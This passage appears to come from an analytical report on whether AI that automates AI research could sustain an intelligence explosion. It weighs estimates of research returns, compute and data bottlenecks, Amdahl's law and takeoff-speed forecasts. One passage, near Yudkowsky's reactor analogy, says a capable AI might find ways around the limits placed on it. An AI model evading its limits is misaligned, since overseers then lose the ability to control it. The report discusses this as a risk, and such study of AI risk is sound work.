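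The main difficulty is cost, because testing a method at the largest scale requires one of the largest training runs, which only a few companies can afford. Cunningham and colleagues suggest some cheaper options. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. People are bad at judging AI's effect on their own work, so researchers would need to treat the survey answers with a lot of caution.

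*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment on a real loop, in which one AI agent repeatedly rewrote the code of another while the underlying language models stayed the same. Every version got the same budget for a set of AI research tasks, and a rewrite was kept only if it beat the previous best score on hidden tests. In eight days and 99 attempts, the system found seven improvements, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 of an agent that people had developed over two years. On four outside benchmarks, the final version did at least as well as the human-built agent.

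This shows that AI can make a research agent more efficient without more compute, but it doesn't show that the gains compound. Throughout the main run, the human-built agent proposed the rewrites. The most important comparison for *r* is whether an improved agent is better at finding improvements than the human-built one. When Srikanth and colleagues gave an improved agent that job, it also found improvements, but they couldn't tell whether it was better, because the results were noisy and more runs cost too much.

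METR found steeply diminishing returns to AI labour in July 2026, when it compared AI agents with people at speeding up the training of a small language model. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress largely stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. The curve of diminishing returns comes from a single run on one task. Still, AI labour may not have the same returns as the human labour in the historical data.

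### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues take a different approach, using evidence about AI's current effect on research. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is above 1.

1. The return to research effort. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both grew about threefold a year, so they set it to 1.
2. The gain in research effort from more capable AI, which is almost unknown.
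3. The gain in capability from better algorithms. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which corresponds to a value of 6.5 in the model's units.

The unknown quantity must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. To keep up the pace, a doubling of efficiency has to double research effort, and 4.5 points are enough to do that only if each adds about 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, adopting it would have had to make the company's research 15 percent more productive.

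They estimate the actual gain from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold uplift by spring 2026. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point (1.09<sup>16</sup> is roughly 4), well below 15 percent.

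Even 9 percent a point is probably too high for the period. Cunningham and colleagues call the fourfold uplift very likely an overestimate. It also applies only to people's work, which is just one input to research. Under Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold uplift in that work makes research 2.1 times as fast, a gain of about 5 percent a point.

But the 15 percent threshold may also be too high. If efficiency had grown sixfold a year instead of threefold, with the same growth in research inputs, the threshold would fall to about 9.4 percent, almost the same as the estimate. Inputs have probably grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. For example, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. The comparison between the 9 percent estimate and the 15 percent threshold is therefore much less decisive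 than it looks.

An average over 16 points can also hide a rising trend. If the first eight points had each added 4 percent and the last eight 14 percent, the total gain would still be close to fourfold, but the latest models would be nearly at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that AI progress was probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but might soon.

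METR's assessment of Anthropic came out seven weeks after this calibration and suggests a stronger loop. If AI alone made the company's progress 1.7 times as fast, the simple model used earlier to convert acceleration into uplift gives an uplift of about 5, or about 11 percent a point over the same 16 points. That is a modest increase in the rate per point, and the models of October 2026 probably scored higher than Opus 4.8, which would spread the gain over more points and lower the rate.

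### Naam's case for a much weaker loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly compared with other technologies, but thinks that each further gain takes far more effort at every stage of AI research.

His most striking example is in a follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (Naam, 2026). OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per researcher, but each researcher ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If the number of experiments grows as a fixed power of the number of tokens, the exponent is about 0.1. Doubling the tokens would then increase experiments by only 7 percent, and doubling the experiments would take about 1,200 times as many tokens.

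This is good evidence that token counts exaggerate AI's contribution, but weaker evidence about *r*. Two measurements can't show that the relationship is a power law, and the number of experiments also depends on the available compute. Researchers might have used AI to design better experiments instead of running more.

Naam makes a similar argument about running many AI agents in parallel. He accepts that they can solve many problems faster, but finds that adding agents soon stops helping with harder ones. He expects self-sustaining improvement to require conceptual breakthroughs, and doubts that even a billion copies of today's models would produce them repeatedly.

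One reply is that progress can look slow or fast depending on what it is plotted against. *From Grind to Grasp* points out that writing, printing and digital networks let more people work in parallel and build on shared results, so progress could accelerate even as each step took more work. In the explosive version of Forethought's toy model, progress slows down when plotted against papers written but speeds up when plotted against time.

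Whether returns appear to diminish also depends on what the vertical axis measures. A thousandfold gain in efficiency adds only about 45 points to the Epoch index, because each doubling adds 4.5 points. If that gain took a thousand times as much research effort, a graph of index points against effort would flatten sharply, even though a graph of efficiency against effort would be a straight line and *r* would be exactly 1.

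Changing the axes doesn't answer Naam's estimate that the loop is five to ten times too weak, because Cunningham and colleagues show that the loop's strength doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability. A better reason to doubt the estimate is that it implies AI has very little effect on research. If the other values in their calibration stay the same, each index point would add only 1.5 to 3 percent to research productivity, for a total gain of 1.3- to 1.6-fold over the 16 points. METR's figures imply a much larger gain. Naam wrote both essays before METR published its assessment, and said that his conclusion should change as new data came in.

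## Bottlenecks: compute, data, training time and human work

Estimates of *r* mostly don't settle whether an automated workforce would have everything else it needs. A laboratory with millions of AI researchers might have to wait for chips to run its experiments, for a training run to finish, or for a person to do something that AI can't. Premise 3 is that no such bottleneck stops the acceleration early.

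### Substitutes and complements

A shortage of one input matters less if another can replace it. Economists call two inputs substitutes when more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other, as with gas and electricity for heating a house. Complements, such as cars and drivers, are of little use without each other.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures this. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, and the company responds by using 2 percent more compute per researcher, σ is 2. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

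Suppose researchers and compute matter equally to a laboratory, which then multiplies its researchers by *L* but buys no more compute. The standard formula for the speed of its research is

speed = (½ + ½ L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is 0, doubling the researchers does not speed up research, because the new ones have no compute for their experiments. If σ is 0.5, the same doubling makes research 33 percent faster.

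| σ | Speed with 2 times the researchers | Speed with 1,000 times the researchers | Highest possible speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 266 | No limit |

Doubling the number of researchers has nearly the same effect in every row of the table except the top one, but the effect of a thousandfold increase differs greatly from row to row. We can therefore learn little about σ from ordinary changes in staffing, even though σ could determine what happens when the workforce grows by orders of magnitude.

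### Compute for experiments

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) disputes the sceptics' argument that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold back an explosion. The argument relies on economists' estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, which run from about 0.45 to 0.87 in ordinary industries. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could speed it up by a factor of only 2 to 100. An estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing would limit the speed-up to a factor of about 6.

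Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research than in industry. The industrial estimates come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied by perhaps a factor of two, and they measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A factory might need years to reorganise, but fast-thinking AI might need only days or weeks. AI researchers can also test an idea on a model a thousandth of the full size, an option a washing-machine factory doesn't have.

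These are good reasons to distrust a figure from manufacturing, but they don't give us a better one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ using data from AI companies. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method relies on compute having become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can easily replace researchers, companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee. They did, and the estimate of σ is 2.58. On this evidence, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and a huge AI workforce could manage with a fixed stock of chips.

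But the largest models also grew enormously in that decade, and results from a tiny model may not apply to a huge one. So Whitfill and Wu tried a second version, in which the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. Each such experiment needed more compute as the models grew. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements, so extra AI researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more large experiments.

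In the notation of Jones's equation, Whitfill and Wu find that an explosion driven by software alone requires

- λ > β if σ is above 1, which is the familiar condition that *r* is above 1
- (labour's share of research input) × λ > β if σ is exactly 1, which is the case in which Ho and Whitfill divide *r* by three
- β < 0 if σ is below 1, so that ideas would have to get easier to find.

Whitfill and Wu think the last condition is implausible, because human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

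The data cannot show which of the two versions is right. Nobody outside the companies knew how much compute went to research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, although the second estimate is supposed to measure how companies respond to that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took about 90 percent of research and development compute and final training runs took 10 percent. Both results could be distorted if the true ratio changed over the decade, though not if the assumed ratio was equally wrong every year.

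The first estimate also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the results qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 indicates complements rather than substitutes, although 0.89 is close enough to 1 that the difference may be noise. However, if the first version were right, allowing for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer, and it changed completely.

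Which version holds depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at last year's level of capability, so its supply of experiments doubles along with its AI workforce. If those experiments are still useful, both inputs grow together, and the condition for an explosion is again that *r* is above 1, however low σ is. But if each experiment has to match a fixed fraction of the new model's scale, better algorithms don't help, because they cut the compute needed for the experiments and for the model by the same factor.

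Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs, and that more research might improve these methods. But the methods would have to keep improving for the number of experiments to keep growing. If a company can learn from experiments at a thousandth of full size, it can run a thousand times as many with the same compute, but that increase happens only once.

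Forethought's best argument is that algorithmic progress didn't slow down over the previous ten years, even though the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. That number fell because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The argument isn't conclusive, because a leading company could have kept its own number of experiments steady by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

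METR's assessment of Anthropic also counts against the most pessimistic values of σ. If AI alone made the company's progress 1.7 times as fast, and algorithms supply 56 percent of progress, AI must have made algorithmic progress about 2.25 times as fast. That already exceeds the limit that the simple formula above gives for σ = 0.5. Either substitution is easier than σ = 0.5 implies, or compute matters less than labour, or METR overestimated AI's contribution.

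### Tasks that only people can do

Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. If such tasks are essential, a laboratory that speeds up everything else will still have to wait for its human staff to do them. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones writes that how far AI speeds up any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

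*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) uses a model to derive a condition for an explosion from these bottlenecks. Tadepalli objects to the standard model's assumption that quantity can always replace quality. That assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

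Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks that are complements. Better technology makes AI more efficient, so the same chips do more work on tasks AI can already do. It also makes AI more capable, which shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

AI has to become both more efficient and more capable for progress to keep accelerating, and the slower of the two improvements determines whether it does. If AI becomes only more efficient, the remaining human tasks limit the pace of research. If it becomes only more capable, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

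Let *A* be the level of AI technology, as before. The work that AI does per unit of compute grows in proportion to A<sup>η</sup>, and the human-only share of tasks shrinks in proportion to A<sup>−μ</sup>. With fixed compute and human staff, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these are above 1:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

The efficiency returns are similar to *r* in the earlier sections, applied to the cost of running AI. In the capability returns, σ measures how well some research tasks can substitute for others. The higher σ is, the less human-only tasks hold back the rest.

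The model is unusual in that an explosion is possible even though AI never takes over all the research, because the human share can shrink fast enough. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for σ, unlimited AI labour could raise research capacity only about sixfold if people had to do half of the tasks, but about 370-fold if they had to do a tenth.

Tadepalli estimated both returns from recent trends. The compute needed to do a given task fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year, while research staff grew by a factor of about 2.4. These rates give efficiency returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

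Capability was harder to measure because no public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli used METR's "time horizon", which is how long a task would take a skilled person if a model can complete it half the time. The time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of lengths among METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimated that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. After removing the part due to growing compute, the capability returns come to 3.45.

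Both central estimates are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them. That figure depends on how Tadepalli chose the ranges, so it is not the probability of an explosion. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80 percent of the draws. This suggests that how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run may matter more than the usual worry that people will remain the bottleneck.

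The ranking is not very secure, because METR's test tasks are software and research problems with clear goals. An AI system could handle very long tasks of this kind and still be bad at choosing what to research. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need. If Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version is right, both of Tadepalli's conditions could hold and progress would still stall.

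### Data

Language models got much of their knowledge from internet text, and Chan and colleagues expect the supply of that text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Examples written by experts are also of limited use, since people may be unable to show a superhuman AI how to do better.

Automatic checking has already replaced many of the human examples used to train AI in mathematics and coding. AI research can partly be checked this way too, because an agent can change some training code, run it and see whether the model learns faster. In biology, an AI may have to wait for a slow, expensive laboratory experiment with a noisy result. A shortage of data could therefore hold back progress in fields where checking is hard without stopping the feedback loop in AI research.

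The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) also describes a theoretical limit. Zenil showed that a language model training on its own output cannot improve without bound unless it keeps receiving outside information or gains the ability to build symbolic models, which current systems lack. This is a much weaker objection to continued improvement at an AI company, where every experiment brings in new information.

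Researchers disagree about how much the software loop depends on data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Some of this progress, such as better filtering of internet text, probably helps only once. AI may be able to produce much of the data for later stages of training, including practice problems. Cunningham and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that most algorithmic improvements let models learn more from the same data, which would make a data shortage less serious.

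### Training time

Extra researchers don't shorten a training run, which for a leading model can take three months or more.

Chan and colleagues describe two ways around this. Developers can improve the same model repeatedly after its main training run, and they can make training more efficient. At the sixfold annual rate, a capability that takes 90 days of training now would take 15 days on the same chips a year later.

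A shorter run produces a weaker model than the company could have trained in the full 90 days. Cutting a run to a tenth of its length gives up nine-tenths of the training compute, a loss equal to about 15 months of algorithmic progress at the sixfold rate. But if automated research made algorithms improve ten times as fast, the company could make up the loss in under seven weeks. Fast progress would therefore make short runs more attractive and weaken this bottleneck when it would matter most. Chan and colleagues caution that nobody has direct evidence of how far either method can go.

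### Work that cannot be split up

Training steps also have to happen in order. More chips allow more runs at once, but each step still has to wait for the previous one to finish. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that research as a whole has the same problem, so he doubts that λ stays constant as the workforce grows.

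He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let them test more changes at once.

Trammell calls such tools, which include systems that coordinate teams of AI agents, "parallelization technology". In his model, either the amount of research labour or the ability to use it all at once limits progress, whichever is scarcer. If the tools improve at least as fast as the workforce grows, the standard models are right. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows, but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain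 exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it keep accelerating.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the others know, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to bring a large gain, though perhaps only once. But copies of one model tend to think alike. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, though developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

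*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) takes a stricter view, in which new insights come one after another and adding agents doesn't help. But an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of such thinking in less than four days. A limit on splitting up work therefore reduces the gains from adding researchers much more than the gains from speeding them up, except where they have to wait for an experiment.

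Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers usually limited past growth more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them, so past growth can't show how serious the coordination limit is. To measure it, he proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a broader sceptical case in his March 2026 Interconnects essay, *Lossy self-improvement*. He agrees that AI has become central to building better AI, and he expects rapid progress. But he thinks each round of self-improvement loses something to friction, so in hindsight progress will look "more linear than exponential".

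The first source of friction Lambert describes is that AI is good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. A model that predicts text better is not always more useful to people. He recalls the excitement during his doctorate about automated machine learning, which was supposed to find better model designs by itself but never changed his job.

He also doubts that a company could direct 10,000 AI workers at one problem. A researcher can usefully manage three or four agents, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 tasks a day. He expects AI managers to run into the same limit. People will also keep deciding who gets billions of dollars' worth of compute, though he considers this a smaller obstacle.

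The first objection fits the evidence from 2026 well, since AI's clearest successes were on tasks with a measurable score to improve. Some of those scores also have little room to rise. Cunningham and colleagues point out that code already running at 50 percent efficiency can at most become twice as fast. If AI mainly speeds up work of this kind, the result will be a spurt. METR found that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed, which is harder to reconcile with a linear trend, but one doubling could still be such a spurt.

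The friction Lambert describes may delay rapid growth without preventing it. Forethought thinks σ in AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. Even at the lower end, research could become ten times as fast with a thousand times the labour. Compute would still limit progress, but the limit would become severe only after AI had improved a great deal. Even allowing for compute bottlenecks, Forethought tentatively put the chance of a very large software explosion at 10 to 40 percent. It defined such an explosion as a gain of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware.

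Sceptics tend to think that a single bottleneck can hold back all AI research. Forethought argues that there are several routes to better AI, including small experiments, better data and better scaffolding, and that only one has to stay open. Lambert's experience of training models supports the sceptics' view, because the parts of a large model have to work together. Forethought's view is more plausible over a longer period, when researchers have time to move away from methods that need whatever is scarce.

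Compute is also unlikely to stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, so a software loop that stalled for lack of chips could start again as more arrived. But that growth could slow. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

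## How a slow start can turn into rapid growth

If METR is right, AI had sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7 by October 2026. That is a large effect, but far smaller than would be needed to fit years of progress into months. Premise 4 is that gains of this size are compatible with much faster growth later.

A feedback loop can be strong enough to keep accelerating and still move slowly at first, because its speed depends largely on the starting pace and on how long each cycle takes. Slow progress today therefore doesn't show that the loop is too weak.

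### The first nuclear reactor

Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) uses the first nuclear reactor as an example of slow growth just above a threshold. At the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi and his team had stacked uranium and graphite bricks into a pile with neutron-absorbing rods in it. On 2 December 1942 they pulled out the last rod in steps. After each step, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold, until he shut the reaction down.

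The last pull had raised *k*, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, to 1.0006. At that value the count takes about 1,155 generations to double, so the average generation lasted about a tenth of a second.

The generations were that long because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge late, when fragments of the split atom decay. The rest, called prompt neutrons, fly out the moment the atom splits. The prompt neutrons alone gave a *k* of only 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the late ones arrived. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached a *k* of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, according to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013). That is 1,200 times as fast, and it would have taken an increase in *k* of only about 0.6 percent.

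AI also has fast and slow loops. Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for new chip factories. If the software and hardware loops together are just above the threshold, but the software loop alone is just below it, progress accelerates only as fast as factories can be built. A small improvement could then push the software loop above the threshold on its own, and each cycle would take months instead of years.

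The comparison fails in two ways. Below its threshold, a reactor needs an outside source of neutrons to keep going, whereas AI progress continues when *r* is below 1, though ever more slowly. Above the threshold, the neutron count grows at a steady percentage rate, whereas the percentage rate of AI progress keeps rising. The reactor shows how a tiny change in a cause can transform the outcome, but it is not an example of super-exponential growth.

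Neutrons are also all alike, whereas programmers can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so Yudkowsky doesn't expect a self-improving AI to grow at a smooth, calculable rate. Fermi calculated in advance that the pile would reach the threshold between its 56th and 57th layers. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI research, and some estimates of *r* are above 1 and others below.

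Yudkowsky adds that AI is harder to control than a nuclear reactor, because a capable AI might find ways around whatever limits it, whereas the reactor's uranium bricks don't push the control rod back out.

### Partial automation

Progress can also speed up suddenly when AI takes over research at a constant rate. Suppose AI does some tasks 100 times as fast as people, who still do the rest at their old speed. If *p* is the share of researchers' time that the automated tasks used to take, then

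speed of research = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/100)

| Share of the work automated | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 80% | 4.8 |
| 90% | 9.2 |
| 99% | 50 |
| 100% | 100 |

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. Automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed, but automating the last tenth multiplies it by 11. If AI took over another ten percentage points of the work each year, research would be twice as fast after five years, 9.2 times as fast after nine, and 100 times as fast after ten.

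When people still do half the work, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of research, so an early speed-up is a poor measure of how good AI is at the tasks it already does.

In this formula, an uplift of 4 means that AI has taken over 76 percent of the work, and an uplift of 10 means 91 percent. If Cotra's tenfold estimate is right, halving the remaining human work would raise the uplift to about 18. But Anthropic reported that only 26 percent of its research and development ran under only high-level human supervision in August 2026. The numbers measure different things, because AI also speeds up work that people direct closely. Still, the mismatch is a reason not to rely on such a simple formula to judge how near a company is to the steep part of the curve.

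The steep part may also never come, because the last tasks left to humans are probably hard to automate. If AI took over half of the remaining human work each year, instead of a fixed ten percentage points, the speed would go from 2.0 to 3.9, 7.5 and 13.9 in successive years, which is fast growth but without a sudden jump at the end.

In Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, automation starts gradually and finishes fast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the model predicted about three years between AI that could do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. If AI did 20 percent of research, the formula above implies that research would go only 1.25 times as fast, which few people outside a laboratory would notice.

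### Compounding

Even after AI has taken over all the research, an intelligence explosion can look like ordinary growth for years. If λ − β is 0.2 in Jones's growth equation, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. For example, if the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take 10.4, 9.1 and 7.9 months.

After two years, efficiency would be 4.5 times its starting level, compared with 4 times under steady exponential growth. That difference is much smaller than the spread among estimates of algorithmic progress. Yet in the model, efficiency goes on to double infinitely many times within about 93 months of the start.

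In this example, progress becomes twice as fast after five doublings of efficiency, which take about 46 months. The next five doublings take 23 months and bring progress to four times its original pace, and the five after that take less than 12 months. Each doubling of the pace takes half as long as the last because it requires the same five doublings of efficiency, which now happen twice as fast.

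### Spillovers between sectors

A software loop that is too weak by itself could gain strength as AI spreads to other fields. Davidson and colleagues model the economy as a network in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. As in the elasticity rule, growth becomes explosive if these loops and the economic loop together outweigh diminishing returns.

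As a toy example, suppose a 1 percent improvement in software speeds up the discovery of further software improvements by 0.8 percent, and the same is true of chips. On its own, each sector is below the threshold of 1, so its progress slows. Now suppose a 1 percent improvement in either sector also speeds up discovery in the other by 0.3 percent. When both improve by 1 percent, discovery in each speeds up by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 percent, which is above the threshold, so progress in both accelerates.

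Chip research and software research have to help each other for progress to speed up. If better chips helped software research by 0.9 percent but better software helped chip research by only 0.01 percent, progress would still slow down, because the product of the two effects would be 0.009, and in this example it has to be above 0.04. Measuring the software loop alone could therefore give the wrong answer about the economy, and so could simply adding up every way in which AI is useful.

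Spillovers make a slow start likely because AI reaches different sectors at different times. Software research might speed up, then slow down until AI had automated enough work in other sectors to push the whole network past the threshold. The simulation by Davidson and colleagues reaches infinite growth within six years, but it starts from fully automated software research. No company had achieved that by late 2026, so the six-year period had not yet begun. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

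Feedback through the wider economy is also slow. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that the algorithmic progress loop may take a few months, while other loops may take 5 to 20 years. It still describes the case for an acceleration as more robust than most people realise.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if it doesn't. Even a slow takeoff would be a huge upheaval, because output that doubles in four years grows by 19 percent a year, about six times as fast as the world economy has grown recently.

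In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) thought a slow takeoff more likely because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He expected that before anyone built an incredibly intelligent AI, someone would build a slightly less capable one that would transform the world almost as much.

History mostly fits this pattern. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for exceptions, meaning times when world output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, though estimates of output that long ago are little more than guesses.

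World output is a poor early warning, though, because AI could improve smoothly for years while still a tiny part of the economy, as *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues. Suppose AI produces 0.1 percent of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3 percent. Even though AI's growth rate stays constant, total output rises by 4 percent in the first year, 12 percent in the second and 80 percent in the third, and then multiplies more than fivefold in the fourth.

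Christiano's argument that weaker systems come first can therefore be right even if his economic test fails. By November 2026, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano was predicting very rapid progress very soon. That forecast leaves little time for world output to complete a four-year doubling first.

### Cotra's path to superintelligence within a year

Cotra applies the compounding argument to METR's estimate for Anthropic. Häggström (2026) quotes the central passage in *Crunch time is now more than ever*. About a year's worth of AI progress took the company from a modest acceleration to progress roughly twice as fast as before. At the new pace, the same amount of progress takes six months and doubles the pace again. The next doubling takes three months, and the one after that six weeks.

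The series 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … adds up to 12 months, after which capabilities would in theory be infinite. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive and knows that software efficiency has a ceiling, but she expects the ceiling to be very far away.

The one-year result depends only on how fast progress is and how quickly it is speeding up, but Cotra's estimate that AI multiplies researchers' work about tenfold makes the extrapolation more plausible. She compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which every researcher gets ten days for each day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring any number of people. If she is right about the company, AI already does most of what its researchers used to do.

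The result depends heavily on how much AI has sped up progress. If AI smoothly raised the pace of progress over the past year to *s* times its level a year ago, and each further doubling of the pace takes the same amount of progress, the modeled pace becomes infinite 1/(*s* − 1) years from now.

| Acceleration after one year | Years until the model reaches infinity |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 1.4 | 2.5 |
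| 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 |

METR's guess about AI's share of the speed-up implies an acceleration of 1.7, which puts the end point 17 months away. METR got 1.4 when it included other developers' models, and some of that acceleration may have had causes other than AI. An acceleration of 1.4 implies an uplift of only about 3 in the simple model Cotra uses.

The assumption of a smooth rise is harder to defend. If a better training method nearly doubled the pace in October 2025 and the pace then stayed there, there is no evidence that it is still rising. If it is about to start rising anyway, the past year's progress, which would have taken almost two years at the old pace, would take another year to repeat instead of six months, and the whole series would take two years.

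Cotra's argument also depends on each doubling of the pace taking no more progress than the last. If each took 1.5 times as much progress as the one before, the next doublings would take 9 months, 6.75 months and so on, for a total of three years. If each took twice as much, the pace would double once a year and never become infinite, but after three years progress would still be 16 times as fast as it was before AI began to help.

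The evidence is mixed on whether a slow start will turn into rapid growth. Ideas get harder to find, and the tasks left to people may be the hardest to automate. But the partial-automation formula gives larger gains as the human share shrinks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project also infer that each added point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently been raising uplift by a growing factor.

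The time it takes to train each new model is another problem. By the third step of Cotra's series, the pace doubles in six weeks, less than half the length of a three-month training run. A shortage of compute for experiments could also slow the series. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but the extrapolation is still fairly modest in that period.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, checked the AI Futures Project's forecast with several other methods. They asked when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. If progress continues at its recent pace without accelerating further, that happens in July or September 2027, depending on how they handle uncertainty. Extrapolating exponentially from the uplift reported by staff gives mid-2028. So the forecast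 of automated researchers within a year or two comes mostly from the recent pace, and compounding matters more for what happens afterwards.

Their full model includes the effects of further automation and gives a median of February 2027. This date deserves less weight than the others because it relies on unusual runs of a model that had just made a large error. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration as high as 1.7 by November 2026. To get the new forecast, they kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate. When they also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later, because most of the histories that reach 1.7 by November grow even faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over those months.

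They also report that a toy model by Davidson puts superintelligence about a year away, but only if software improvements can sustain the acceleration by themselves. Because this result assumes that software improvements are enough, its agreement with Cotra is not evidence for that assumption.

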